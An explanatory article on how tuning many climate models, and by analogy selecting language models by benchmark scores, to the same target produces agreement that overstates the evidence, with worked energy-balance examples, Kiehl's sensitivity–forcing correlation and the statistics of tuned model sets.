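# Spurious consensus from tuning many models to the same target

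## What does it mean to tune a model, and when is a consensus of models spurious?

Tuning a computer model means adjusting it until its output matches something people already know, such as a measured temperature or the correct answers to a test. Most large models need it. It becomes a problem when many groups tune their models to the same known result and someone then cites the models' agreement as evidence, because some of that agreement would have appeared whether or not the models were sound. The founding case comes from climate science, where Jeffrey Kiehl reported in 2007, in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, that the models with the strongest response to carbon dioxide tended to be run with the weakest overall push towards warming. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their developers compare and choose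 them by scores on shared tests.

### What a climate model computes

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them in short time steps. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* uses a version of the ICON climate model with boxes about 80 kilometres wide and time steps of ten minutes. The model simulates weather over decades or centuries, and the averages of that weather are the model's climate.

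Much of what matters to climate happens within a single box of a global model's grid. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, give a typical grid spacing of 25 to 300 kilometres, far larger than an ordinary fair-weather cloud. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, an approximate rule that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's overall temperature and humidity. A simple rule converts humidity into the fraction of the sky that cloud covers, while a more elaborate one follows an average plume of warm, moist air as it rises. These rules contain numbers that someone has to choose, such as how quickly ice crystals fall, how much surrounding air mixes into a rising cloud, and how readily droplets turn to rain. Measurements often leave a wide range of values possible, and some of these numbers don't correspond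 to anything an instrument could observe directly.

Small changes in a model's cloud parameters have large effects. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre on balance, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts. A shift of one watt per square metre in a model's energy balance typically changes its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, according to Hourdin and colleagues. A modeller who left the cloud parameters at their first guesses could easily end up with a simulated planet a few degrees too warm or too cold.

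Modellers can tune the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, less ice cloud remains in the air, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared radiation to space. Groups in Princeton, Hamburg and Paris have all scaled this speed to bring both flows near the observed value of 240 ± 4 watts per square metre.

### Forcing, sensitivity and the ocean

The warming a model simulates over the industrial era depends mainly on the radiative forcing, how strongly the climate responds to it, and how much heat the ocean absorbs.

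The push is called radiative forcing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines it in the glossary of its sixth assessment, *Annex VII* (2021), as the change in the planet's net energy flow, downward minus upward, that an external driver causes. It is measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases make the forcing positive, and scientists know their contribution fairly well. In *A strong constraint on radiative forcing of well-mixed greenhouse gases*, Feng, Paynter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the immediate infrared effect of the increase since 1850 is 3.69 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of 0.07.

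Aerosol forcing mostly cools the climate. Aerosols are small airborne particles, such as sulphate and soot. They scatter and absorb sunlight, and cloud droplets form on them. A cloud with more droplets reflects more light. Aerosols therefore offset part of the greenhouse warming, but nobody knows precisely how much, because the amount depends on how they affect clouds.

Climate sensitivity is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate has reached a new steady state. In a model, it results from feedbacks rather than from a value that modellers enter. In a feedback, warming changes something that then adds to the warming or reduces it. If a warmer world has fewer low clouds, for instance, it reflects less sunlight and warms further. The cloud parameters therefore help determine both the model's present climate and how far it will warm.

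Ocean heat uptake is the flow of heat into the sea. It delays warming at the surface, so that the temperature lags behind the forcing for a long time. Hourdin and colleagues combine the three quantities in one approximate formula for warming under a steadily growing forcing:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the warming and $F$ the forcing so far. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, between about 0.5 and 1.2 watts per square metre in climate models. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space per degree, written as a negative number by convention, and ranges from −0.6 to −1.8 in models. Because $\lambda$ is negative, subtracting it adds the two rates together. In the average model they sum to about 2, and the forcing in 2003 was about 1.7, which gives a warming of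 0.85 °C. Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the size of $\lambda$, so a planet that sheds less heat per degree is more sensitive.

Many combinations of the formula's three ingredients give the same result. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, illustrated this with a simplified two-layer model of the surface and the deep ocean. They began with the settings of their own full-scale model, which has a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, and an aerosol forcing that peaked at −0.65 watts per square metre. This reproduced the observed warming well. When they raised only the sensitivity, to 7 °C, the simulated world warmed by around half a degree too much. They then strengthened the aerosol cooling to about −1.5 watts per square metre, and the overall warming returned to roughly its original level. This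 is an example of compensation, in which differences between two components cancel in the total.

Researchers rarely look at one climate model alone. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an activity of the World Climate Research Programme, modelling groups around the world run common experiments with shared inputs, and the project archives the results. Its numbered phases, such as CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, correspond roughly to generations of models. Researchers often use the spread across such a collection of runs, called an ensemble, as a guide to uncertainty, so it matters why the models agree.

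### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses a network with adjustable values called weights, often many billions of them.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training procedure feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares its probabilities for the next word with the word that actually followed, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right word more probable. Developers then make this general predictor useful by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as arithmetic or coding problems.

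Developers then score the model on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One might consist of several thousand multiple-choice questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Another might consist of faulty programs, with one point for each repair that passes automatic checks. Because everyone can run the same tasks, people can use benchmarks to compare models from different companies, and public leaderboards rank the models by their scores.

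A developer seldom trains one model and publishes it. The team saves copies at intervals during training, tries different mixtures of text and different settings, and ends up with many candidates. It measures them on benchmarks, keeps the better ones and builds the next round on those. Benchmark scores can therefore shape the finished model even if no benchmark question ever appears in its training text. (When questions or answers do get in, the term is contamination.)

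Much more of a language model than of a climate model is open to adjustment. In the ICON case, the modellers varied 13 parameters by hand in a model already built on equations from physics. A language model has no underlying physics, and nearly everything it can do comes from fitted weights. This leaves far more room for different models to reach the same score in different ways.

### Targets, off-target quantities and spurious consensus

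Hourdin and colleagues define tuning narrowly as choosing parameter values, in a model whose design is already fixed, to bring its output acceptably close to selected observations. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that the word could also cover any change to the model that is guided in some way by its results. The broader sense is more useful here, extended to include choices among models. Tuning then means any change or choice that people make in light of how well a model's output matches a known result, whether or not they intend to fit the model to that result. A climate modeller who replaces one cloud rule with another because the second simulates the twentieth-century climate better is tuning, and so is a company that releases whichever of twenty candidate models has the best benchmark scores.

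A tuning target is the observation or benchmark that people adjust or select models to match. For climate models, the most widely shared target is the planet's energy balance at a realistic global temperature, and some groups also tune to the warming since the nineteenth century. For language models, the targets are commonly used benchmarks.

An off-target quantity is anything that people ask of the models but did not use in tuning them. For a climate model, it can be rainfall in 2080. For a language model tuned on examination questions, it might be advice on a real tenancy dispute. People mostly want models for their off-target answers, because they already have the target answers.

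A match on the target can also hide errors in its components. Before it was retuned, the ICON set-up could reach a reasonable energy balance only by overstating both the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared radiation it emits. The balance is the difference between the two, so the errors cancelled.

A consensus of models is spurious when the models agree because they were fitted to the same target and someone mistakes that agreement for independent support, either on the target or beyond it. The agreement is real, and there is nothing improper in producing it, but it is a mistake to count ten tuned models as ten independent pieces of evidence. Hourdin and colleagues write that if the whole climate modelling community tuned towards the same combination of measures, the spread among the models would shrink artificially, which "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it".

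Tuning several models to the same target is like setting several clocks by the same clock. Suppose a school caretaker sets every clock in the building by the one in the entrance hall, which is ten minutes slow. A visitor who checks the time in six classrooms will find that the clocks agree, but they are all ten minutes slow. The six readings give the visitor no more information than one would. If the hall clock had been right, the visitor would have the correct time, but only because of the hall clock, and the other five readings would still add nothing. The clocks' agreement when they are set also doesn't show how fast each one runs. By the end of the month, one may have gained four minutes and another lost six.

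### Four things that "the models agree" can mean

In the plainest sense, models agree when they give the same output on the target. Mauritsen and Roeckner's two versions agree in this sense because both produce about the right overall warming. Two language models agree in this sense if each answers 90 per cent of a benchmark correctly.

The two climate versions give different output elsewhere, although people often take the phrase to mean that the models agree there too. Once the climate has settled after a doubling of carbon dioxide, one version has warmed by 2.8 °C and the other by 7 °C. They differ even within the historical period, because the version with high sensitivity and strong aerosols is colder than the observations from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The compensation also doesn't last, because greenhouse gases are set to dominate future forcing and the aerosol offset is already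 shrinking. Forster et al. (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025 and name weaker aerosol cooling as one cause of its rapid pace.

Models can also agree in their internal reasons, meaning that they reach the shared output by the same route. The two climate versions do not, since one combines a moderate response with a modest aerosol effect and the other combines a strong response with a large one. The same difference can arise in language models, though their routes are harder to inspect. One model might solve an arithmetic problem by a method that works for any numbers, while another reproduces an answer from its training text. Both get the same score on that problem, and only a new problem would reveal the difference. Models that share their reasons as well as their outputs will usually still agree when the question changes.

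Finally, a speaker may mean that the models are right. Models can agree and still be wrong, even when tuning played no part in their agreement. Many climate models, for example, have long tended to produce a second band of tropical rain in the Pacific, on the other side of the equator from the real one, and tuning often fails to remove this error. On a tuning target, models are roughly right because they were adjusted to match it, provided that the observation or answer key is correct. Their success on the target shows that the tuning worked. Whether it shows anything more depends on how closely the target constrains the parts of the model that produce its other answers, and on how many different models could have hit the same target. For both climate models and language models, the question is when agreement on the target is only weak evidence of agreement or accuracy elsewhere.

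## Why did climate models with different sensitivities reproduce the same past warming?

In the years before 2007, climate models differed by a factor of two or more in how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world. Yet they simulated roughly the same warming for the twentieth century, close to what was observed. Jeffrey Kiehl, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, found that the models had not been given the same forcing. If they had, the more sensitive ones should have warmed more.

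### Kiehl's comparison

*Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling, reprints Kiehl's description of the puzzle. (A GCM, or general circulation model, is the standard kind of full-scale climate model.) Kiehl wrote that all the models simulated the century's warming of 0.5 to 0.7 °C to within 25 per cent, although the usual range for their climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. He considered matching the temperature record a necessary but not sufficient test of a model, and suggested further tests, such as whether the model's ocean gained heat at the observed rate.

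He then collected published results for eleven models. Nine were coupled models, in which a simulated atmosphere and ocean exchange heat and water. The other two were energy balance models, which reduce the climate to a few equations for incoming and outgoing heat. He plotted each model's climate sensitivity against its total anthropogenic forcing, which is the combined warming and cooling forcing from human activity.

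According to the abstract of *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, the total forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and the more sensitive models tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the spread came from aerosols, whose cooling effect varied threefold. Kiehl concluded that these differences in forcing explained "to a large degree" why such different models could all reproduce the temperature record.

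The forcings could differ because modelling groups lacked a common record for many of them. Scientists had established how carbon dioxide and the other long-lived greenhouse gases had built up, but Kiehl noted that no standard datasets existed for ozone, aerosols or natural influences such as volcanoes. For the next generation of models, according to *Modeling*, a chapter by Rind, Feingold and Schwartz drafted for the US Climate Change Science Program, groups had access to a shared reconstruction of sulphate, the main cooling aerosol. At least four models used it, but its use was optional, and many groups made their own from different emissions records and chemistry models.

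Modelling groups had even more room for choice with soot and other carbon particles, because less was known about their past sources. The NCAR group scaled present-day amounts back in time using world population. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) started from records of fuel use and adjusted the amounts to match present-day measurements. Groups also chose which aerosols to include, and fewer than half included the effect of sulphate on clouds. Even without clouds, the direct effect of sulphate ranged from −0.16 to −0.96 watts per square metre in the published models that Rind and colleagues list. A group could therefore end up with strong or weak aerosol cooling through choices that its colleagues would have considered reasonable.

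### The energy balance behind the pattern

Simple accounting for heat shows why high sensitivity has to go with low forcing if a model is to match the past:

$$Q = F - \frac{F_{2\times}}{S}\,T$$

$F$ and $T$ are the forcing and warming so far. $S$ is the climate sensitivity, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. $Q$ is the heat still flowing into the planet, nearly all of it into the ocean.

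This is the earlier warming formula in another form, with $Q$ in place of $\kappa\,\Delta T$. The fraction $F_{2\times}/S$ is the size of $\lambda$, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. Once the climate has settled after a doubling of carbon dioxide, $Q$ is zero and the planet has warmed by $S$ degrees. The extra outgoing heat must then equal $F_{2\times}$, so the planet sheds $F_{2\times}/S$ per degree, assuming that this rate stays the same as it warms.

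Rearranging the equation gives the forcing that a model needs:

$$F = Q + \frac{F_{2\times}}{S}\,T$$

For a given warming and heat uptake, the right-hand side depends only on the sensitivity, $S$. A larger $S$ makes the fraction smaller, so the model needs less forcing. Kiehl drew this relation as a curve through his plot of the eleven models.

*Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) uses 0.7 °C for the observed warming and 0.7 ± 0.2 watts per square metre for the heat uptake. The table uses the central values for two imaginary models, with sensitivities of 2 °C and 4.5 °C, and an assumed total forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre from everything except aerosols.

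| | Low-sensitivity model | High-sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Extra heat shed per degree (W/m² per °C) | 1.85 | 0.82 |
| Extra heat shed after 0.7 °C of warming (W/m²) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Heat going into the ocean (W/m²) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total forcing needed (W/m²) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Forcing from everything except aerosols (W/m²) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Aerosol forcing needed (W/m²) | −0.6 | −1.3 |
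| Warming so far (°C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eventual warming after a doubling of CO₂ (°C) | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Both models match the past warming, but their eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide differs by 2.5 °C. Measurements at the time could not rule out either model. The IPCC (2007) put the total human forcing since 1750 at 1.6 watts per square metre, with a 90 per cent range of 0.6 to 2.4. For aerosols, it gave a range of −2.2 to −0.5 from calculations that start with the particles themselves. Both columns of the table fall within both ranges. The figure of 2.6 is at the low end of the IPCC's estimate for greenhouse gases plus ozone, 2.9 ± 0.3. Using 2.9 instead would make the aerosol forcings −0.9 and −1.6, which are also within the aerosol range.

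The example also shows why aerosol forcing varied proportionally more than total forcing among Kiehl's models. The two totals in the table differ by about 0.7 watts per square metre, so one is roughly one and a half times the other. The aerosol figures differ by the same amount but are much smaller, so aerosol cooling has to be more than twice as strong in the more sensitive model.

Suppose the two models now swap aerosol forcings. If their oceans still take up 1 watt per square metre for each degree of warming, the low-sensitivity model warms by only about 0.4 °C and the high-sensitivity model by 1.1 °C. Compared with observations, the first would be much too cool and the second much too warm.

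If both models instead had the same forcing of 1.6 watts per square metre, they would warm by about 0.6 and 0.9 °C. The more sensitive model would warm only about one and a half times as much as the other, despite having more than twice the sensitivity, because the ocean takes up a good part of the forcing in both cases and this part does not depend on sensitivity. A century of warming is therefore a fairly weak test of sensitivity, and some of the agreement among models would have appeared without any compensation.

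Equal heat uptake is a simplification, because models differ in how quickly they mix heat down into the deep ocean. A model that stores more heat needs more forcing to reach the same surface temperature. With Knutti's uncertainty of 0.2 watts per square metre, the low-sensitivity model needs a forcing between 1.8 and 2.2 and the high-sensitivity model between 1.1 and 1.5, so the ranges still don't overlap. Kiehl drew the same margin on either side of his curve. Not all of his models lay on the curve, and he attributed most of the scatter to differences in ocean heat storage.

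The equation can also be used in reverse, to estimate sensitivity from past warming. Schwartz (2008), in *Uncertainty in climate sensitivity*, did this with the IPCC's range for the total forcing, which spans a factor of four. He left out ocean heat uptake and took 0.6 °C as the twentieth century's warming. The high end of the forcing range implied a sensitivity of 1.2 °C and the low end about 5 °C. Because the forcing was so poorly known, modellers could not use the temperature record to determine which models had the right sensitivity.

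### Did the next generation show the same pattern?

Kiehl's 2007 analysis of eleven models drew on papers from 1995 to 2004. The IPCC's report that year relied on a later collection of models, CMIP3. Kiehl found it hard to imagine that his results would not apply to the latest models too.

Knutti tested this on the CMIP3 models a year later. Most groups had not published the forcing in their simulations, so he used values that researchers had estimated from each model's energy balance, with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent. The correlation between forcing and climate sensitivity was about −0.5. More sensitive models tended to have weaker forcing, but differences in sensitivity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in forcing.

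Knutti found no correlation between the models' sensitivity and their heat uptake efficiency, which is the flow of heat into the ocean per degree of surface warming. Such a correlation could in principle have been another explanation for the similar past warming. If the more sensitive models had also taken up heat more efficiently, their surfaces would have warmed less than expected from their sensitivity. Knutti was not surprised by the lack of correlation, since both quantities result from many interacting processes and usually become known only at the end of a model's development.

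Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, divided the twentieth-century warming in each of eleven CMIP3 models into three parts. All eleven models included both human and natural forcings. The forcing part is the warming that would occur if the planet's only response were to radiate more heat as it warmed. The feedback part is the additional warming from changes in things such as clouds, water vapour and ice. The heat storage part, which reflects ocean heat uptake, is usually negative. On average across the models, forcing contributed 0.34 °C, feedbacks added 0.41 °C and heat storage subtracted 0.13 °C. After rounding, the total was 0.61 °C, compared with an observed warming of 0.67 ± 0.08 °C.

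The next table shows four of these models. The sensitivities come from a list of 18 models in Schwartz, and the other figures come from Crook and Forster. All figures are in degrees Celsius.

| Model | Climate sensitivity | Warming, 1900–1999 | From forcing | From feedbacks | From heat storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR PCM1 | 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| UKMO HadGEM1 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
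| NCAR CCSM3.0 | 2.7 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| MIROC3.2 (medium resolution) | 4.0 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

PCM1 and HadGEM1 closely resemble the two imaginary models. HadGEM1 is more than twice as sensitive as PCM1, but their twentieth-century warming differs by only 0.03 °C. Forcing contributed about a third more warming in PCM1. Unlike in the worked example, however, PCM1 also lost more warming to heat storage, and feedbacks contributed almost the same amount in both models. Crook and Forster estimated feedbacks from simulations in which carbon dioxide rises gradually, and such estimates need not correspond to a model's sensitivity once the climate has settled.

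In the other two models, the compensation was too large. MIROC3.2, with a sensitivity of 4.0 °C, warmed the least of all eleven, while CCSM3.0, with 2.7 °C, warmed the most. Crook and Forster trace this to the different forcings that the groups included. The models also matched past warming less closely than a graph of their average suggests, since the warmest simulation warmed twice as much as the coolest. For ten of the eleven models, though, the observed trend was within the range that natural variability allows.

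Crook and Forster compared the forcing part across models with the transient climate response, which is how much a model has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. The correlation was −0.30 with one model left out because of its unusually strong heat storage. With ten models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. They also calculated each model's forcing from its warming and its estimated feedbacks, so a feedback estimate that is too low automatically makes the forcing look too high.

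The result has the same sign as Kiehl's and Knutti's, but it is not fully independent of Knutti's, which also used CMIP3 models. The better evidence for a trade-off is that the inverse relation appeared in both Kiehl's older models and CMIP3, though it was not tight in either.

Crook and Forster found a different pattern in simulations of the twenty-first century under a scenario in which sulphur pollution eventually declines. Models with a higher transient response did warm more, and the correlation between that response and the forcing part changed sign, from −0.30 to 0.36. Differences in aerosol forcing, which had reduced the spread in warming between models in the twentieth century, now increased it.

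If all the aerosols disappeared, the imaginary low-sensitivity model would lose 0.6 watts per square metre of cooling and eventually warm by a further 0.3 °C. The imaginary high-sensitivity model would lose 1.3 watts per square metre and respond more strongly to each watt, so it would eventually warm by a further 1.6 °C. Consistent with this, Crook and Forster found that how well a model reproduced twentieth-century global warming was unrelated to how much it warmed in the twenty-first century.

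### Did modellers choose the forcing to fit?

Kiehl compared the published properties of finished models, and a correlation among those properties cannot show what any group did or intended while building its model. Some readers still took his paper as an apparent admission that the forcings "were chosen to fit the observed temperature trend", in the words of the climate scientist Eduardo Zorita, whom Climate Audit quotes.

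Knutti thought the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. He considered it plausible that groups had let agreement with observations guide some of their decisions, such as which forcing dataset to use or whether to include an uncertain process like the effect of aerosols on clouds. He added that nobody could know what decisions went into each model. A group might tune its model, in the broad sense, without intending to fit the observed warming, by looking harder for mistakes when its simulated twentieth century came out too warm than when it matched observations.

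Part of the correlation might come from how models represent clouds. Knutti points out that climate sensitivity and the effect of aerosols on clouds both depend on a model's approximate rules for cloud and rain. Changing one of these rules could raise sensitivity and strengthen aerosol cooling at the same time, so the simulated past warming would barely change. He offers this only as a hypothesis. It is relevant because, as Kiehl noted, many models calculate aerosol forcing as they run, so modellers can't enter it as a single number.

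Compensation does not cast doubt on greenhouse warming either. Both imaginary models warm because greenhouse gases make their total forcing positive. The IPCC's entire range for human forcing lies above zero, and the IPCC judged it extremely likely that people had exerted a substantial warming influence. When modellers include only natural influences, their simulations of the century do not reproduce the observed rise in temperature.

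The formal case for human influence rests on comparing the pattern of warming across regions and over time with the patterns that different causes would produce. Researchers scale each simulated response to fit the observations, so a model that is too sensitive overall can still supply a useful pattern. The method does not require models to match the global average, and Knutti notes that it can work even after researchers subtract that average.

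Kiehl's result "does not imply that doubled CO2 is not an issue", even according to the Climate Audit post, whose author had little faith in the models. The uncertainty Kiehl exposed is about how much warming to expect. Schwartz, who thought the models' agreement with the past made them look more certain than they were, judged that even a sensitivity at the low end of the accepted range would call for substantial cuts in carbon dioxide emissions.

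## When does matching a shared target leave other answers open?

If you throw a red die and a blue die many times and record only the throws that total seven, the red die may still show any number from one to six. The numbers on the undersides, however, also total seven every time, because opposite faces of a die add up to seven. A total of seven therefore determines the sum of the undersides but gives no information about the number on the red die.

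The same holds for models that people tune to a shared target. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives an output $g(\theta)$ on the target and a value $h(\theta)$ for the off-target quantity. Tuning keeps the parameter settings for which $g(\theta)$ falls within some tolerance of the known result, and these settings form the tuned set. The off-target quantity stays open to the extent that $h(\theta)$ varies within that set. In Kiehl's climate models, past warming corresponds to the total and climate sensitivity to the red die.

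A question stays open after tuning only if the settings that match the target differ in a way that affects its answer. Having many matching settings doesn't guarantee this. For example, six combinations of two dice total seven, but all six give the same total on the undersides.

### Equifinality and the Rashomon set

Hydrologists, who model how rain becomes river flow, have long argued about tuned sets. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argued that modellers should expect many different models to fit their data acceptably, and should account for all of them when stating how uncertain a prediction is. He borrowed the word equifinality from the study of landforms, where it means that similar hills or valleys can result from different processes and histories.

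In one of his examples, a modeller treats rainfall figures as adjustable. Hydrological models commonly predict too little river flow after a long dry spell, and the modeller can correct this by raising the rainfall in the first storms. That may leave too much water in the simulated soil, but lowering the rainfall in later storms will offset it. The river flow then matches the measurements, although the rainfall figures may be wrong.

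Beven argues against keeping only the model that fits best, because which model fits best often changes when the modeller uses a different period of data or a different measure of fit. He would keep every model whose output stays within limits that the modeller sets in advance. Statisticians have criticised his approach as subjective. He replied that the usual statistical methods get their precision by assuming that the model's structure is correct, which hydrologists seldom have reason to believe.

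Setting limits in advance also allows every model to fail. In one study that Beven cites, all the parameter settings failed ten of thirteen tests. Researchers modelling algae in a Dutch lake had to widen their limits by half before any run of their simplest model passed. In both cases, a search for the best fit would still have selected a model.

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a similar problem in prediction, which he called the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such formulas as an illustration, and only one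 variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

Later researchers called the models that produce this effect a Rashomon set. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define it as all the models of a given class whose error falls below a threshold, on either the training data or other data of the same kind. It is a tuned set whose target is a score. Two models in the set can disagree even on familiar material. If each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, they may differ on as many as 20. Researchers study the models' behaviour on unfamiliar material under the name underspecification.

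However, models that work differently can still make the same predictions. Beven notes that a river's response to rain is often simple enough for a short formula to describe. Several models may then predict the flow equally well and differ only in how they represent what happens underground.

### How much spread remains

A large collection of untuned models can be plotted as points on a graph, with each model's output on the target on the horizontal axis and its off-target output on the vertical axis. Matching the target keeps only the points in a narrow vertical strip. If the points lie close to a sloping line, the models in the strip have nearly the same off-target output. If the points form a round cloud, off-target outputs vary almost as much within the strip as across the whole collection.

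When the relation is linear and both quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the effect of matching the target exactly has a simple formula:

$$\sigma_{\text{tuned}} = \sigma_{\text{untuned}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the off-target quantity before and after tuning, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the target and the off-target quantity across the untuned models. With a correlation of 0.3, 95 per cent of the spread remains after tuning, compared with 87 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 0.9. Halving the spread takes a correlation of about 0.87, so many correlations that researchers would call strong leave most of the disagreement in place.

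Carslaw, Lee and Reddington (2016), in *The relationship between aerosol model uncertainty and radiative forcing uncertainty*, ran a global aerosol model with many parameter settings. They found that even a close match to observed aerosol concentrations did relatively little to narrow the model's range of aerosol forcing. The forcing also depends on how clean the air was before industrialisation and on how clouds responded.

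The formula is hard to apply to an archive such as CMIP because it uses the correlation among untuned models. Modelling groups have already tuned the models they submit, and tuning can change the correlation.

### Two components with a fixed sum

The formula also explains the pattern Kiehl found. Let $s$ and $f$ be two components of a model that vary independently from one model to the next, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The target is their sum. In a climate model, $s$ could be the logarithm of the response strength and $f$ the logarithm of the forcing, because warming is roughly the product of response strength and forcing.

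Now suppose modellers match the sum with a tolerance $\tau$, meaning that the chance of keeping a model falls off along a bell curve of standard deviation $\tau$ around the observed value. This narrows the sum, $s + f$, but has no effect on the difference, $s - f$, because the difference is independent of the sum. Before tuning, both have a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Afterwards, the variance of the sum is

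$$V = \frac{2\sigma^2\tau^2}{2\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

while that of the difference is still $2\sigma^2$. Since $s$ is half the sum plus half the difference, and $f$ is half the sum minus half the difference, the correlation between them is

$$\frac{V-2\sigma^2}{V+2\sigma^2} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The two components began with no correlation, and matching their sum created one. The next table gives the result for several tolerances.

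| Tolerance | Spread left in the sum | Correlation between s and f | Spread left in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 82% | −0.2 | 91% |
| σ | 58% | −0.5 | 82% |
| σ/2 | 33% | −0.8 | 75% |
| 0 (exact match) | 0% | −1 | 71% |

Even when every model has exactly the right sum, 71 per cent of the spread in $s$ remains. As the tolerance tightens, the models keep getting closer to the target, but the spread in the components soon stops shrinking. As Knutti puts it, observations can constrain sets of parameters without constraining each one.

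A tolerance equal to $\sigma$ gives a correlation of −0.5, about the value that Knutti found between climate sensitivity and forcing in CMIP3. Loose matching alone would be enough to produce that correlation, though a shared dependence on cloud rules could also produce it.

### Discarding models instead of adjusting them

In the opening example, the red and blue numbers on the list have a correlation of −1 only because the list leaves out every throw that doesn't total seven. A player could produce the same six combinations in the same proportions by throwing the red die and then turning the blue one by hand until the total is seven. A reader who saw only the list could not tell which method the player had used.

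Selection alone can produce compensating errors in climate models. A group that drops every version that simulates the twentieth century unrealistically can end up with such errors, even if it never changes a forcing to fit the temperature record. The same can happen across a field if groups tend to finish and publish only the models that look realistic. A negative correlation between components is therefore not evidence that anyone deliberately adjusted them to compensate for each other.

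The matching method can still affect how much disagreement remains. If modellers discard the versions that miss the target, 71 per cent of the spread in $s$ remains after exact matching. If they keep every version and correct each miss by changing only $f$, all of the spread remains.

To study how the correlation between climate sensitivity and total forcing affects projections, Knutti ran a simplified climate model many times, with sensitivities between 1 and 7 °C and a wide range of aerosol forcings. He then chose groups of runs with the same averages and spreads but different correlations. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the range of warming by about 20 per cent compared with no correlation. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed the range in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries by more than half. By 2100, the correlation again did little to narrow the range, because greenhouse gases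 by then far outweighed aerosols.

Selection can also be very strict. Beven recounts how the geophysicist Frank Press tested random models of the Earth's interior in 1968. Press's computer drew values for the rock at 23 depths and checked each model against the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of earthquake waves and 97 of the periods at which the whole planet vibrates. Of five million models, six passed, and Press rejected three of those as physically implausible. The standard model of the time failed. Very few random models could match so many different measurements at once by having errors that offset one another.

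### Agreement on the target and disagreement elsewhere

Models that match the same target may still disagree about everything else. They may also agree on other results, either because the target determines those results or because the models share an error. The spread of their results shows disagreement, but it can't distinguish between these two causes of agreement.

A striking case of disagreement comes from a single climate model, which the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in Paris had prepared for CMIP6. Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023), in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, retuned its atmosphere automatically. They expressed the aims of the earlier hand tuning as 14 measures, eleven for sunlight and infrared radiation and three for rainfall, and let 18 parameters vary. They began with 250 random settings and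 ran the atmosphere for two simulated years with each. From these runs they built emulators, which are fast statistical approximations that estimate the model's output for settings nobody has run. For each measure, they then calculated how implausible a setting was:

$$I = \frac{|m_{\text{est}}-m_{\text{target}}|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+v}}$$

Here $m_{\text{est}}$ is the emulator's estimate and $m_{\text{target}}$ the target value. The variance $\varepsilon$ represents the error the group was willing to tolerate, and $v$ the emulator's uncertainty. The group discarded settings for which $I$ exceeded 3 on too many measures, ran new simulations with settings from the remaining region, and repeated the process once more. This method is meant to find the whole tuned set, rather than only the best fit.

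Nine of the settings they ran met all their criteria. The group picked four with very different estimated sensitivities and ran each with a full ocean. One had too little cloud, and another had an Atlantic circulation that kept weakening. The other two simulated the present climate about as well as the original model, but their climate sensitivities are 3.7 °C and about 5.3 °C, compared with 4.6 °C for the original. Hourdin and colleagues conclude that either could have represented the institute in CMIP6 if the modellers had found it first.

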